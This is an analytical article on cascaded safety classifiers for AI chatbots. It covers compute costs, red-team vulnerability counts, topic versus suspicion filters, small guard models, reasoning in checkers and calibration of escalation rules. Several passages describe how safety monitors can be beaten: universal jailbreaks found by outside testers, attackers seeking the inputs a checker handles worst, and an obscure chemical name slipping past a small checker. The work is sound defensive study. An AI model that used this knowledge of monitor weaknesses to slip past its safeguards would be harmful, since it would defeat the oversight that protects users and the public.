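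Most of this reduction comes from eliminating the first stage's compute, which lowers the total from 0.43 to 0.10 of c2, a factor of 4.3. Lowering the escalation rate from 10% to 5.5% contributes the other factor of 1.8. The lower rate would have saved little in the earlier cascade, where the first stage used most of the compute. Without that stage's compute, the total falls in proportion to the escalation rate.

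In an offline test on red-team exchanges, a probe followed by the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. By the formula, that corresponds to escalating about 1% of cases. At the 5.5% that Anthropic saw in production, the cascade uses about one-eighteenth of the computation needed to run the Haiku classifier on everything, which is a more realistic estimate of the saving.

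A provider can save this much only if it runs the generator itself and can read its activations. A company that rents a generator through an API usually can't read them, so it would need a different first stage, which would have its own cost. A probe works only on the generator it was trained on, so each new generator needs a new probe, though training one takes little compute.

The 5.5% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system ran on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. Out of every million queries, the probe would have escalated about 55,000, and the whole system would have refused about 500, fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. Some of those 500 were presumably real attempts to get weapons information, so 0.05% is an upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

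Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% of the first Constitutional Classifiers. Most of the improvement came before any cascade, since their own version of the separate checkers refused only 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The two-stage system refused 0.036%. The production system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, about 140 more queries per million than the latter. The production system guards a different generator and saw different traffic, which may explain a difference this small.

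### What the red-team counts can support

A system that uses less compute is an improvement only if attackers don't find it easier to beat. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked all four designs, and the researchers counted the high-risk vulnerabilities in each by the same standard.

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found in a campaign follows a Poisson distribution. The last column of the table gives 95% intervals for the underlying rate, calculated from each count using that distribution.

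| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checkers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

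The intervals overlap heavily. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two systems are equally good, but direct comparisons aren't much more decisive. If the two-stage and production systems were equally hard to break, the production system would have one or none of the six vulnerabilities found in them about half the time, because it received fewer queries. The researchers describe its robustness as the strongest they measured, which is true of the measured rate, but the count gives no real reason to think that the production system is safer than the two-stage one.

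Comparisons with the old separate checkers are a little more informative. If the two-stage cascade were no better than the old checkers, it would still do this well by chance about 11% of the time, and the production system would about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old checkers. A gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. All three newer designs use exchange classifiers, so this is modest evidence for reading the answer together with the request, but it doesn't show whether a cascade is better or worse than a single checker.

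Comparing the exchange classifier with the two-stage cascade tests whether the cascade's first stage lets additional attacks through. Their vulnerability rates are almost identical, at 0.885 and 0.878 per 100,000, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the cascade matches the single classifier. But these rates are based on only 2 and 5 vulnerabilities, so the cascade's true rate could be anywhere between one-sixth and ten times the single classifier's rate. The results give no sign that the first stage let additional attacks through, but a large effect could easily have gone undetected.

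More red-teaming could settle such questions in principle, but Anthropic would need around 6 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of showing that a rate of 0.5 is really lower than one of 0.9, at the usual 5% significance level. The production campaign had 198,000 queries and took an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

The campaigns also differed in ways that the intervals don't account for, and it's unclear which way these differences bias the comparison. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000, with more of the money going to attacks that worked on many questions. These changes should have helped attackers. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against a limited credit, which may have led people to send more of them, lowering the number of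 vulnerabilities per query. The generator also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. A red-teamer who finds one weakness is likely to look for others close to it, so vulnerabilities probably come in clusters. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

No participant in the paid program found an attack that got all eight questions answered at half detail from either cascade, whereas four attacks on the separate checkers and one on the exchange classifier did. However, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, compared with an average of 33 hours for the five in the two-stage system. These results are strong evidence that the cascade is far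 cheaper than a single large checker, but how their safety compares is much less certain.

### Filtering by topic

Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack, while OpenAI's filters by topic. OpenAI explains that small classifiers tuned for high recall pick out everything in areas such as biology or self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. A student's question about how viruses enter cells is not suspicious, but the topic filter would send it to Safety Reasoner because it is about biology.

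This makes the first stage's job easier. Judging whether a text is about biology depends much less on the user's intentions than judging whether it is dangerous, so a small model can learn to do it fairly reliably. If OpenAI changes its policy, for example to allow more help with growing cell cultures, it can rewrite the policy that Safety Reasoner applies without changing the topic filter. Anthropic's probe, like its other checkers, may need retraining when the constitution changes.

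A topic filter gives the provider less control over the escalation rate, because the rate depends on what users talk about. On a general chatbot where 2% of messages concern biology, an accurate biology filter escalates about 2% of messages, but on a service for laboratories where 80% do, it escalates about 80%. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the break-even escalation rate is 67%, so the laboratory service would do better to drop the filter. A suspicion filter would still clear most of the laboratory's questions, but it may miss a dangerous request written in calm, professional language, even when the request is obviously about biology.

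OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's design. The 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, describes a first tier that decides whether a message concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. For Sol and Terra, this tier uses two kinds of classifier, one that reads text and one that reads the generator's activations, and escalates the message if either flags it. If each missed 5% of relevant messages and their errors were independent, only 0.25% would get past both, though somewhat more messages would be escalated. The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It matches the answer to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the answer if that category counts as high-risk.

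In higher-risk uses, Sol and Terra also have a filter that runs a separate check only on suspicious answers. When the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the service stops sending text to the user while this check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. Users notice a pause only when the first stage raises an alarm, and a false alarm delays the answer but doesn't cause a refusal.

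OpenAI tested the two tiers together on deliberately difficult cases from real traffic and its own investigations, supplemented with synthetic examples. It reports the following recall for GPT-5.6.

| | Overall | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

OpenAI reports only combined results for the two tiers, but these set a lower limit on each tier's recall. A dangerous case counts as caught only if the first tier escalates it and the second flags it, so neither tier's recall can be lower than the combined figure. In biology, the topic filter must have escalated at least 94.8% of the dangerous cases. In cybersecurity the limit is only 80.6%, and it isn't clear from the totals whether the filter or the reasoning model missed the rest. This matters for improving the system, because a larger reasoning model can't catch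 cases the filter doesn't escalate.

In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers adds little. The overall recall in the table is higher than the recall for prompts or for answers, so it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either one. If misses on prompts and on answers were independent, overall recall would be 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity it is 80.6%, less than one point higher than for answers alone, because the conversations whose prompts get through are mostly the same ones whose answers get through.

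OpenAI doesn't report precision with these figures, so readers can't tell how many harmless conversations the monitors blocked to reach this recall. The figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI system card, mentions a result of 84% for that product's monitor, but on a different test set.

Outside testers had more success against GPT-5.6 than Anthropic's red-teamers had against the company's cascades. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI had given it the monitor's exact policy wording, the reasoning model's written reasoning and immediate feedback on each verdict, none of which a real attacker would have. OpenAI worked to block the reported attacks, but the institute expected to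 find similar ones. The tests covered the whole system, including the generator's own refusals, so they don't show whether the topic filter or the reasoning model failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers for the company's newest flagship model. It also includes an outside test of the generator and its safeguards together by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that should be refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If one biology request in a hundred deserved a refusal, about 15% of Astra's refusals would be correct, compared with 40% of Sol's.

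A topic filter doesn't help when the danger comes from the agent's own behaviour, because an agent can delete files without being asked while working on any subject. To address this risk, OpenAI added another monitor to Astra that reads the agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor covers all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers, and OpenAI says it takes a significant amount of computation.

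## Using small checkers alone

A cascade still needs a large checker and the engineering to run two models and combine their verdicts. If a well-trained small checker makes hardly any more mistakes alone, a provider can drop the large one. Suppose the small checker costs 1% as much as the large one and escalates 5% of cases. Running both then costs 6% as much as running the large checker on every case, while running the small one alone costs 1%. With only the small checker, no user waits for a second verdict, and the checker can run on a phone or a robot.

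One argument for using small checkers alone is that a checker only has to pick one of a few labels, such as safe or unsafe, whereas a generator may have to write almost anything. Language models solve mathematical problems better when they write out the many steps, which build on each other, but judging whether a message asks for help with a robbery seems to take only one step. Developers can collect hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of such judgments, and a small model trained on them doesn't need to be good at anything else. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on enough good examples can beat its own reasoning model.

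### A small classifier without reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this argument by training pairs of models that differ only in whether they reason before giving a verdict. The training data were 127,465 conversations published by the developers of GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning. Each conversation comes with up to three labels (whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the answer is harmful) and written reasoning for them. Na trained one copy of a small Llama model to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. A second pair used T5, an older and smaller model.

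Na also trained LeanGuard on the labels alone. LeanGuard is a 395-million-parameter version of ModernBERT, a general-purpose text encoder. It reads up to 1,024 tokens in a single pass, and three small output layers turn the result into the three verdicts.

The tests cover 13 public data sets: six of requests, five of answers and two of refusals. The scores below are the average F1 over these three tasks.

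| Model | Parameters | Writes out reasoning | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 220 million | yes | 72.97 |
| T5 | 220 million | no | 80.02 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | yes | 81.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | no | 81.42 |
| GuardReasoner | 1 billion | yes | 82.05 |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | yes | 82.50 |
| LeanGuard | 395 million | no | 82.90 |

The two Llama models are the fairest comparison, and reasoning made no difference to them. Na puts less weight on the T5 result, because mistakes in T5's generated text may have distorted the verdict that followed. LeanGuard scored higher than both versions of GuardReasoner and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, which scored 81.96. However, the scores for WildGuard and the larger GuardReasoner come from GuardReasoner's developers, whose scoring may differ slightly. LeanGuard is also built on a newer base model, so its lead doesn't show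 that encoders are better in general.

Na trained each model only three times, and the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of nearly one point from reasoning. The reasoning guards in the comparison were also small, and a larger model may reason better.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than a reasoning guard. But the estimate assumes that the reasoning guard rereads the whole input for every token it writes, which caching avoids. With caching, the 1.24-billion-parameter reasoning guard would need only about four times as much computation as LeanGuard if the input were 500 tokens long and the guard wrote a 100-token argument. The difference in waiting time is much larger, because the reasoning guard has to write its 100 tokens one after another.

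Training data often contain wrong labels, so Na also trained LeanGuard after corrupting some of its labels at random. With 30% of them corrupted, its F1 fell from 83.04 to 80.56, while that of a T5 model trained on labels alone fell from 80.02 to 75.43. Na did not train a reasoning guard on corrupted labels, so this doesn't show that LeanGuard tolerates them better than a reasoning guard would. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent ones, because they partly cancel out. If labellers consistently mark jokes about violence as threats, a classifier will learn to do the same.

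### Few false alarms

The largest difference appeared when Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless texts. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, and the reasoning guard only 10.1%. *Reasoning's Razor* reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the same GuardReasoner data. The model caught 40.0% when it answered directly, but 13.8% when it reasoned first.

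This is probably because models become more confident as they reason, even when they are wrong. In one example from *Reasoning's Razor*, a model gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe before reasoning and a 99% chance afterward. If more than 1% of harmless messages get scores that high, the threshold has to be even higher, and most of the dangerous messages score below it.

This is a strong argument against using reasoning in a checker that works alone, because its false alarms lead directly to refusals. But LeanGuard also did poorly, missing more than half of the harmful texts at a false-alarm rate ten times that of the checker in the million-request example. As with other test results, both error rates may be lower on ordinary traffic.

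### Useless reasoning or easy tests

Na suggests that reasoning didn't improve F1 either because judging safety doesn't require step-by-step reasoning or because the public test sets are too easy to show the benefit of reasoning.

In support of the first, Na had the reasoning guard write its argument several times for each input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na takes this as a sign that the model decides first and justifies the verdict afterwards. But a model that used the argument to reach its verdict could also reach the same one each time.

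In Na's other, more informative test, a simple classifier read the model's internal activations early in the argument, in the middle, and just before the verdict. Its average confidence that the text was harmful stayed at about 0.67 throughout. This is hard to reconcile with *Reasoning's Razor*, which found that confidence rose steadily. But *Reasoning's Razor* measured confidence on harmless texts that the model ended up flagging, and Na's average over all texts could hide such a rise.

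The two studies also disagree about accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* reports that reasoning raised it, by up to 11.1 points among fine-tuned models. Its researchers seem to have trained a model to reason and switched the reasoning off, whereas Na trained a separate model to answer directly. A model trained to reason first may do badly when it has to answer directly, which would make reasoning look more useful than it is.

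Evidence also supports the second explanation. LeanGuard matched the smaller GuardReasoner even when it read only 512 tokens of each input, because most of the test texts are short or show early on whether they are harmful. By contrast, the generator in Anthropic's sample of real exchanges took in about 19,300 tokens on average. LeanGuard also reached an F1 of 81.43 with a quarter of its training data, so most of what a checker needs to score well on the tests is easy to learn. Researchers need harder cases to choose between the explanations.

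### Reasoning about unfamiliar rules

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested a small checker on one kind of harder case, policies it hadn't seen in training. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled conversations. They trained one version on the labels alone, and others on both the labels and arguments written by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model.

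The researchers tested these models on standard safety data and on two collections with their own policies. Some policies ban financial or tax advice. Others relax the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script.

| Training | Standard tests (F1) | New policies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full arguments, about 300 tokens | 84.1 | 87.8 |
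| Full arguments, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| One-sentence arguments, about 15 tokens | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Half with arguments, half without; answers directly | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Half with arguments, half without; reasons first | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Reasoning added 0.9 points on the standard tests, about as much as Na's experiment could have missed, and 3.3 points on new policies. Nearly all of the larger gain came from policies for particular settings, such as games and films, where the score rose from 81.8 to 88.2. These policies can contradict what the model learned in training, so it makes sense that reasoning through them helps.

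The result may not hold for other models, though. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised the standard score from 80.7 to 83.0 but the score on new policies only from 83.1 to 83.4. On the tax-advice policy, the model scored 74.5 with reasoning and 87.4 without it.

Longer reasoning helped only with new policies. On standard tests, one sentence of reasoning did as well as the usual fifteen and took less time. Answering directly took an average of 19 milliseconds per case. One sentence of reasoning increased this by 35%, and full reasoning increased it by 171%. These averages come from eight graphics cards processing many cases at once, so the difference could be much larger for a user waiting for a single verdict.

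Sreedhar and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models need fewer training examples than direct-answering models. Their reasoning model did as well with 5,000 examples as with the whole training set, and one trained for 50 passes over just 500 examples scored 82.8 on standard tests. But they compared these models with a direct-answering model trained on the whole set, not on the same 5,000 examples. LeanGuard's result with a quarter of its data suggests that models trained only on labels may not need the whole set either.

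The most useful result for small checkers may come from the model trained half with arguments and half without. Without writing any reasoning, it scored 1.5 points higher on standard tests than the model trained only on labels. Gemma gained 0.9 points the same way. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit of reasoning by including it in training, without making users wait for the checker to write it out.

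Written reasoning can also help a person review a verdict, even if it didn't affect the verdict, but a checker doesn't have to write it every time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons internally and writes out its argument only on request. In 72% of the cases examined, the written version preserved all three parts of the reasoning: the case for "safe", the case for "unsafe", and the weighing of the two.

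### Size within one family

When two developers' checkers differ in accuracy, their training data may explain the difference better than their size. The effect of size is easier to isolate by comparing models from one family. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team, gives F1 scores for a guard model in three sizes.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
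| English requests | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese requests | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese answers | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Requests in many languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Answers in many languages | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

The largest model is 13 times the size of the smallest but scores only 1.9 points higher on both requests and answers in English. On requests in many languages, the gap is 10.2 points. Most of the improvement comes from the step to 4 billion parameters, and doubling the size from there barely changes the scores for answers.

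A checker's strictness can matter more than its size. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", which counts as unsafe in its strict mode and safe in its loose mode. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. The smallest model scored 77.7 in loose mode, which is better than the large model did in strict mode. The averages in the table use whichever mode did better on each test set, so they are somewhat optimistic.

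*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3Guard on data in many languages. Between the smallest and largest sizes, Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 82.6 to 87.1 in loose mode but fell from 79.9 to 78.9 in strict mode. The paper's own guard model improved from 83.6 at 0.6 billion parameters to 88.4 at 8 billion. Google's ShieldGemma gained less from size. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, ShieldGemma's 27-billion-parameter version scored 70.0 on English requests, compared with 70.4 for the 9-billion version, though the larger version did better on answers.

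### Answers, languages and length

Encoders are even smaller, and their weaknesses are easier to see. Minko and colleagues compared their GLiNER Guard encoders with much larger guard models. The table shows F1 scores for two of the encoders.

| Model | Parameters | English requests | English answers | Multilingual requests | Multilingual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, compact | 147 million | 80.2 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 48.5 |
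| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 79.8 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 77.2 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.5 | 82.7 | 74.7 | 66.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 79.2 |

On English requests, both encoders beat Llama Guard 3 and come close to WildGuard. Omni, the larger encoder, trails YuFeng-XGuard by about 6 points in English, but by 14 on multilingual requests and 20 on multilingual answers. An answer is often harder to judge than a request. A request for a bomb recipe is easy to recognise, but the answer may be a refusal, a history lesson, or a warning followed by the recipe.

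Long answers are another problem. Minko and colleagues trained their encoders on at most 384 tokens at a time, while the average answer in Anthropic's sample had 607. A service can split a long answer into pieces, but a checker that reads each piece separately may miss instructions that are harmful only when combined. Minko and colleagues acknowledge that their encoders are weaker on long inputs and recommend sending uncertain cases to a larger model, so they don't argue for using small checkers alone.

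### Learning from a large checker

A large checker can also help without running on live traffic. In distillation, a developer has a large model (the teacher) judge many texts, then trains a small model (the student) to reproduce its judgments. The developer pays to run the teacher only during training, not for every message.

The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities as well as from its verdicts. If the teacher gives a text the probability p of being unsafe and the student gives it q, a common training penalty is

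loss = −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals p. If the teacher rates a text 70% likely to be unsafe, the student learns that it is a borderline case, whereas a plain "unsafe" label would push the student towards 100%. The extra information doesn't always help. For Anthropic's activation probe, plain labels worked about as well.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two ways the Qwen team used larger models to label training data. First, several general-purpose models with up to 235 billion parameters voted on labels for unlabelled texts. The resulting labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a sample that people had also labelled. The team then split the data in half and used models trained on each half to correct the labels of the other, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Splitting the data keeps a model from repeating wrong labels it has memorised.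 According to the report, this second step raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained a small checker on DeepSeek-R1's explanations rather than its verdicts. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct labels, asked it to argue for them, and filtered out arguments that were repetitive or mentioned the labels. The small checker could therefore learn how DeepSeek-R1 argued without learning its wrong verdicts, but it still depended on the accuracy of the original labels.

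A student that copies a teacher's verdicts also learns the teacher's policy and consistent mistakes. If the teacher misreads slang in one language, the student learns to misread it too. The teacher's random mistakes do less harm, as LeanGuard's results with corrupted labels suggest. But the student doesn't learn everything the teacher learned in its general training. The teacher may recognise the name of an obscure poison, but the student may never learn that name if it doesn't appear in the texts the teacher labels.

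### New policies and unfamiliar inputs

A checker can score well on standard tests and still do worse under a different policy. In the study by Sreedhar and colleagues, WildGuard and the Llama model trained only on labels both scored 83.2 on standard tests. WildGuard scored 68.8 on new policies, while the Llama model scored 84.5. WildGuard's standard instructions have no place for a custom policy, so it kept applying its own.

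LeanGuard doesn't take a written policy either, so its developer would have to retrain it whenever the rules change. Na argues that retraining takes little work, since the encoder needs little data and a reasoning guard would also need new written arguments. But Na expects reasoning to help with policies that combine several conditions or require looking something up. This fits the gains from reasoning that Sreedhar and colleagues found on new policies with Llama.

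Better training data can replace some of that reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues added training conversations in which a chatbot had to stay within a list of permitted topics. This raised the one-sentence model's score on new policies from 85.4 to 87.6, close to that of the model that wrote full arguments.

Very small encoders can be extremely specialised. When Minko and colleagues tested theirs on sorting bank customers' questions by purpose, the two compact versions got 8% and 1% right. Omni, which they built from a general-purpose model, got 59%. Although this isn't a safety task, a checker must do something similar when a service adds a new category of forbidden content.

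Published comparisons rarely test for this. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, covers 7,232 user prompts and no answers. Artificial Analysis says the field has no common standard for evaluating guard models. It says future tests should include policies supplied at the time of checking, longer conversations and tool use.

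For short English requests under a stable policy, a small checker can match the average accuracy of much larger ones. Average accuracy is a less useful guide to how a checker will perform against attackers, who look for the inputs it handles worst. Suppose a small checker catches 95% of dangerous requests that resemble its training data and 50% of the rest. If 99% of the dangerous requests in a test set resemble the training data, its measured recall is about 94.6%, but an attacker who sends only requests that don't will get through half the time.

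## Whether simple cases can be recognised cheaply

Most requests to a chatbot are simple to check, but a cascade works only if a small model can identify them. Whether it can do so depends partly on how "simple" is defined.

### Three meanings of "simple"

A case can count as simple because the small checker is confident about it, because the small checker is right about it, or because the large checker would do no better. A service can see the small checker's confidence as soon as the case arrives. It needs a label from a more reliable source to tell whether the small checker is right, and it has to run the large checker, which it wants to avoid, to tell whether the large checker would do better.

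Each meaning of "simple" suggests a different escalation rule. A provider that takes it to mean that the small checker is confident can use a confidence band. The small checker estimates the probability that a case is dangerous, and the service escalates the case if that probability is between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. The small checker clears cases below the band and blocks those above it.

A provider can use a one-sided suspicion threshold, where the small checker clears cases that score below, for example, 0.1 and escalates all the others to the large checker. Very low scores from small checkers are usually right, but their "dangerous" verdicts are often false alarms. Anthropic's activation probe works this way.

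If a simple case is one where the large checker would do no better than the small one, the provider needs a learned router, a small model that predicts when the large checker will correct the small one. The router is trained on past cases for which both checkers' verdicts and the correct answer are known.

The table shows why being right and needing no help are different things.

| Small checker | Large checker | Effect of escalating |
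|---|---|---|
| right | right | extra cost, same verdict |
| right | wrong | extra cost and a new mistake |
| wrong | right | the mistake is corrected |
| wrong | wrong | extra cost, same mistake |

The small checker can be confident or unsure in any of these rows. In the last row it is wrong, but escalation doesn't help. Some of these cases are inherently ambiguous, like the identical questions from the toxicology student and the poisoner. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* presents a router that separates uncertainty caused by such ambiguity from uncertainty that a better model could remove, and does not call the large model when a case is inherently ambiguous. The method needs training data with several labels for each case.

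Suppose a user asks how to make a substance and calls it by an obscure name that wasn't in the small checker's training data. The request looks like ordinary chemistry, so the small checker gives a 0.02 probability of danger. The large checker recognises the name of a nerve agent and gives 0.97. A confidence band that escalates scores from 0.3 to 0.7 would miss the request, and so would a suspicion threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch it, but the service would also escalate every harmless request that scores between 0.01 and 0.1. A learned router might escalate the request if the small checker's internal activations resemble those for earlier requests that it got wrong.

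Confident false alarms are easier to correct. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a player who asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 labelled the exchange harmful, and the 8-billion version correctly labelled it safe. If the small guard's score was very high, a confidence band would leave the mistake uncorrected, but a suspicion threshold would send the exchange to the large guard, which would label it safe.

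A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether it is correct. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked language models which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and measured how often a correct verdict came with more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-turbo reached 64%, but the much smaller Mistral 7B reached only 46%, so its confidence was useless for deciding what to escalate. People's preferences are probably harder to predict than their judgments of danger, but confidence can be uninformative even when a model is usually right. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model answered 89.2% of a set of science questions correctly, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only 50.9% of the time.

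### Correcting the small checker's confidence

A checker is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers usually measure miscalibration as expected calibration error. They group cases by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a checker gives 95% confidence on 800 cases and is right on 90% of them, and gives 70% confidence on another 200 and is right on 50%. The gaps are 5 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

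*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2026 conference paper, reports calibration errors of 6 to 28% for 18 guard models on ten test sets. The models came from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner families. Correcting the models' probabilities without retraining them brought the error below 2.5% in most cases.

One common correction is temperature scaling. It divides the logit by a constant T, the temperature, and turns the result back into a probability:

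p′ = σ(logit(p)/T), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Probabilities move towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from 0.5 if T is below 1. With T = 2, a probability of 0.02 becomes 0.125 and a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.875. Developers pick the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy penalty on a labelled sample.

Isotonic regression sorts labelled cases by score and replaces each score with the share of nearby cases that were dangerous, never letting this share fall as the score rises. It doesn't assume a formula for the shape of the correction. Suppose three equally large groups have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 2%, 6% and 4% of their cases are dangerous. Because the share falls from 6% to 4%, the method merges the last two groups and gives both a probability of 5%.

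Isotonic regression can correct distortions that a single temperature can't, but it can also fit noise in the sample. *UCCI* (2026), a study of a cascade from a 4- to a 12-billion-parameter model, reports a calibration error of 0.12 without correction, 0.08 with temperature scaling and 0.03 with isotonic regression. These errors were measured on the calibration data, which favours isotonic regression because it is more flexible. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) shows that this advantage can reverse on new data. Isotonic regression had the lowest average penalty of six methods on the data used for fitting, at 0.45 compared with 0.52 for a single temperature. On new data, its penalty was 0.77, compared with 0.54 for the single temperature.

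Merging groups has another disadvantage for a cascade. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. A provider can place a threshold only between levels, so it may have to choose between escalating 10% of cases and 40%. The researchers preferred Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another, because it keeps every level distinct.

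None of these corrections would catch the nerve-agent request. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.02 means that 20 out of every 1,000 requests with that score are dangerous, and a system with a suspicion threshold of 0.1 clears all 1,000. Calibration tells the provider how many of these requests are dangerous, but not which ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of image analysis, notes that temperature scaling never changes how cases rank by uncertainty. A system that escalates the least certain 10% will therefore escalate the same cases before and after the correction.

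Temperature scaling changes which cases a fixed cut-off selects. With T = 2, a band from 0.125 to 0.875 on the corrected scores contains the same cases as a band from 0.02 to 0.98 on the original ones. A provider that sets its cut-offs by testing them on its own labelled traffic could have found the 0.02 to 0.98 band without calibration. Calibration is more useful to a provider that compares several checkers, or that weighs the expected harm of clearing a case against the cost of a second look.

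The 2026 paper also tested a cascade from a 2-billion- to an 8-billion-parameter guard. It cost 55% less than using the larger guard alone, and its accuracy was within one percentage point. If cost is proportional to size, running the small guard on every case takes up 25% of the larger guard's cost. The cascade's total was 45%, so the remaining 20% went on escalation, which means about one case in five was escalated. The assumption is reasonable for models this similar. In *UCCI*, the 12-billion-parameter model was three times the size of the 4-billion one and took 3.02 times as long per query.

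An escalation rule that comes close to the large model's accuracy is more impressive when the small guard does much worse alone. Among the Qwen3Guard models, the larger ones scored only about two points higher on English requests, so almost any escalation rule would stay within a point or two of the large model. Accuracy also gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm.

### Accuracy at different escalation rates

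A curve of accuracy against the escalation rate shows how well the first stage selects cases to escalate. Minko and colleagues ran their 147-million-parameter encoder before YuFeng-XGuard, the 8-billion-parameter guard model, and escalated every case on which the encoder's confidence was below a threshold. They tested the cascade on PolyGuard, a multilingual collection.

| Rule | Requests escalated | F1 on requests | Answers escalated | F1 on answers |
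|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Escalate below 95% confidence | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Escalate below 99% confidence | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Escalating the 43% of requests on which the encoder was less than 95% confident closed 57% of the gap between the two models. Escalating a random 43% would close very roughly 43% of the gap, so the encoder's confidence is only slightly better than chance at finding the cases that need help. Raising the threshold to 99% escalated another 19% of requests and closed another 19% of the gap, which is no better than chance.

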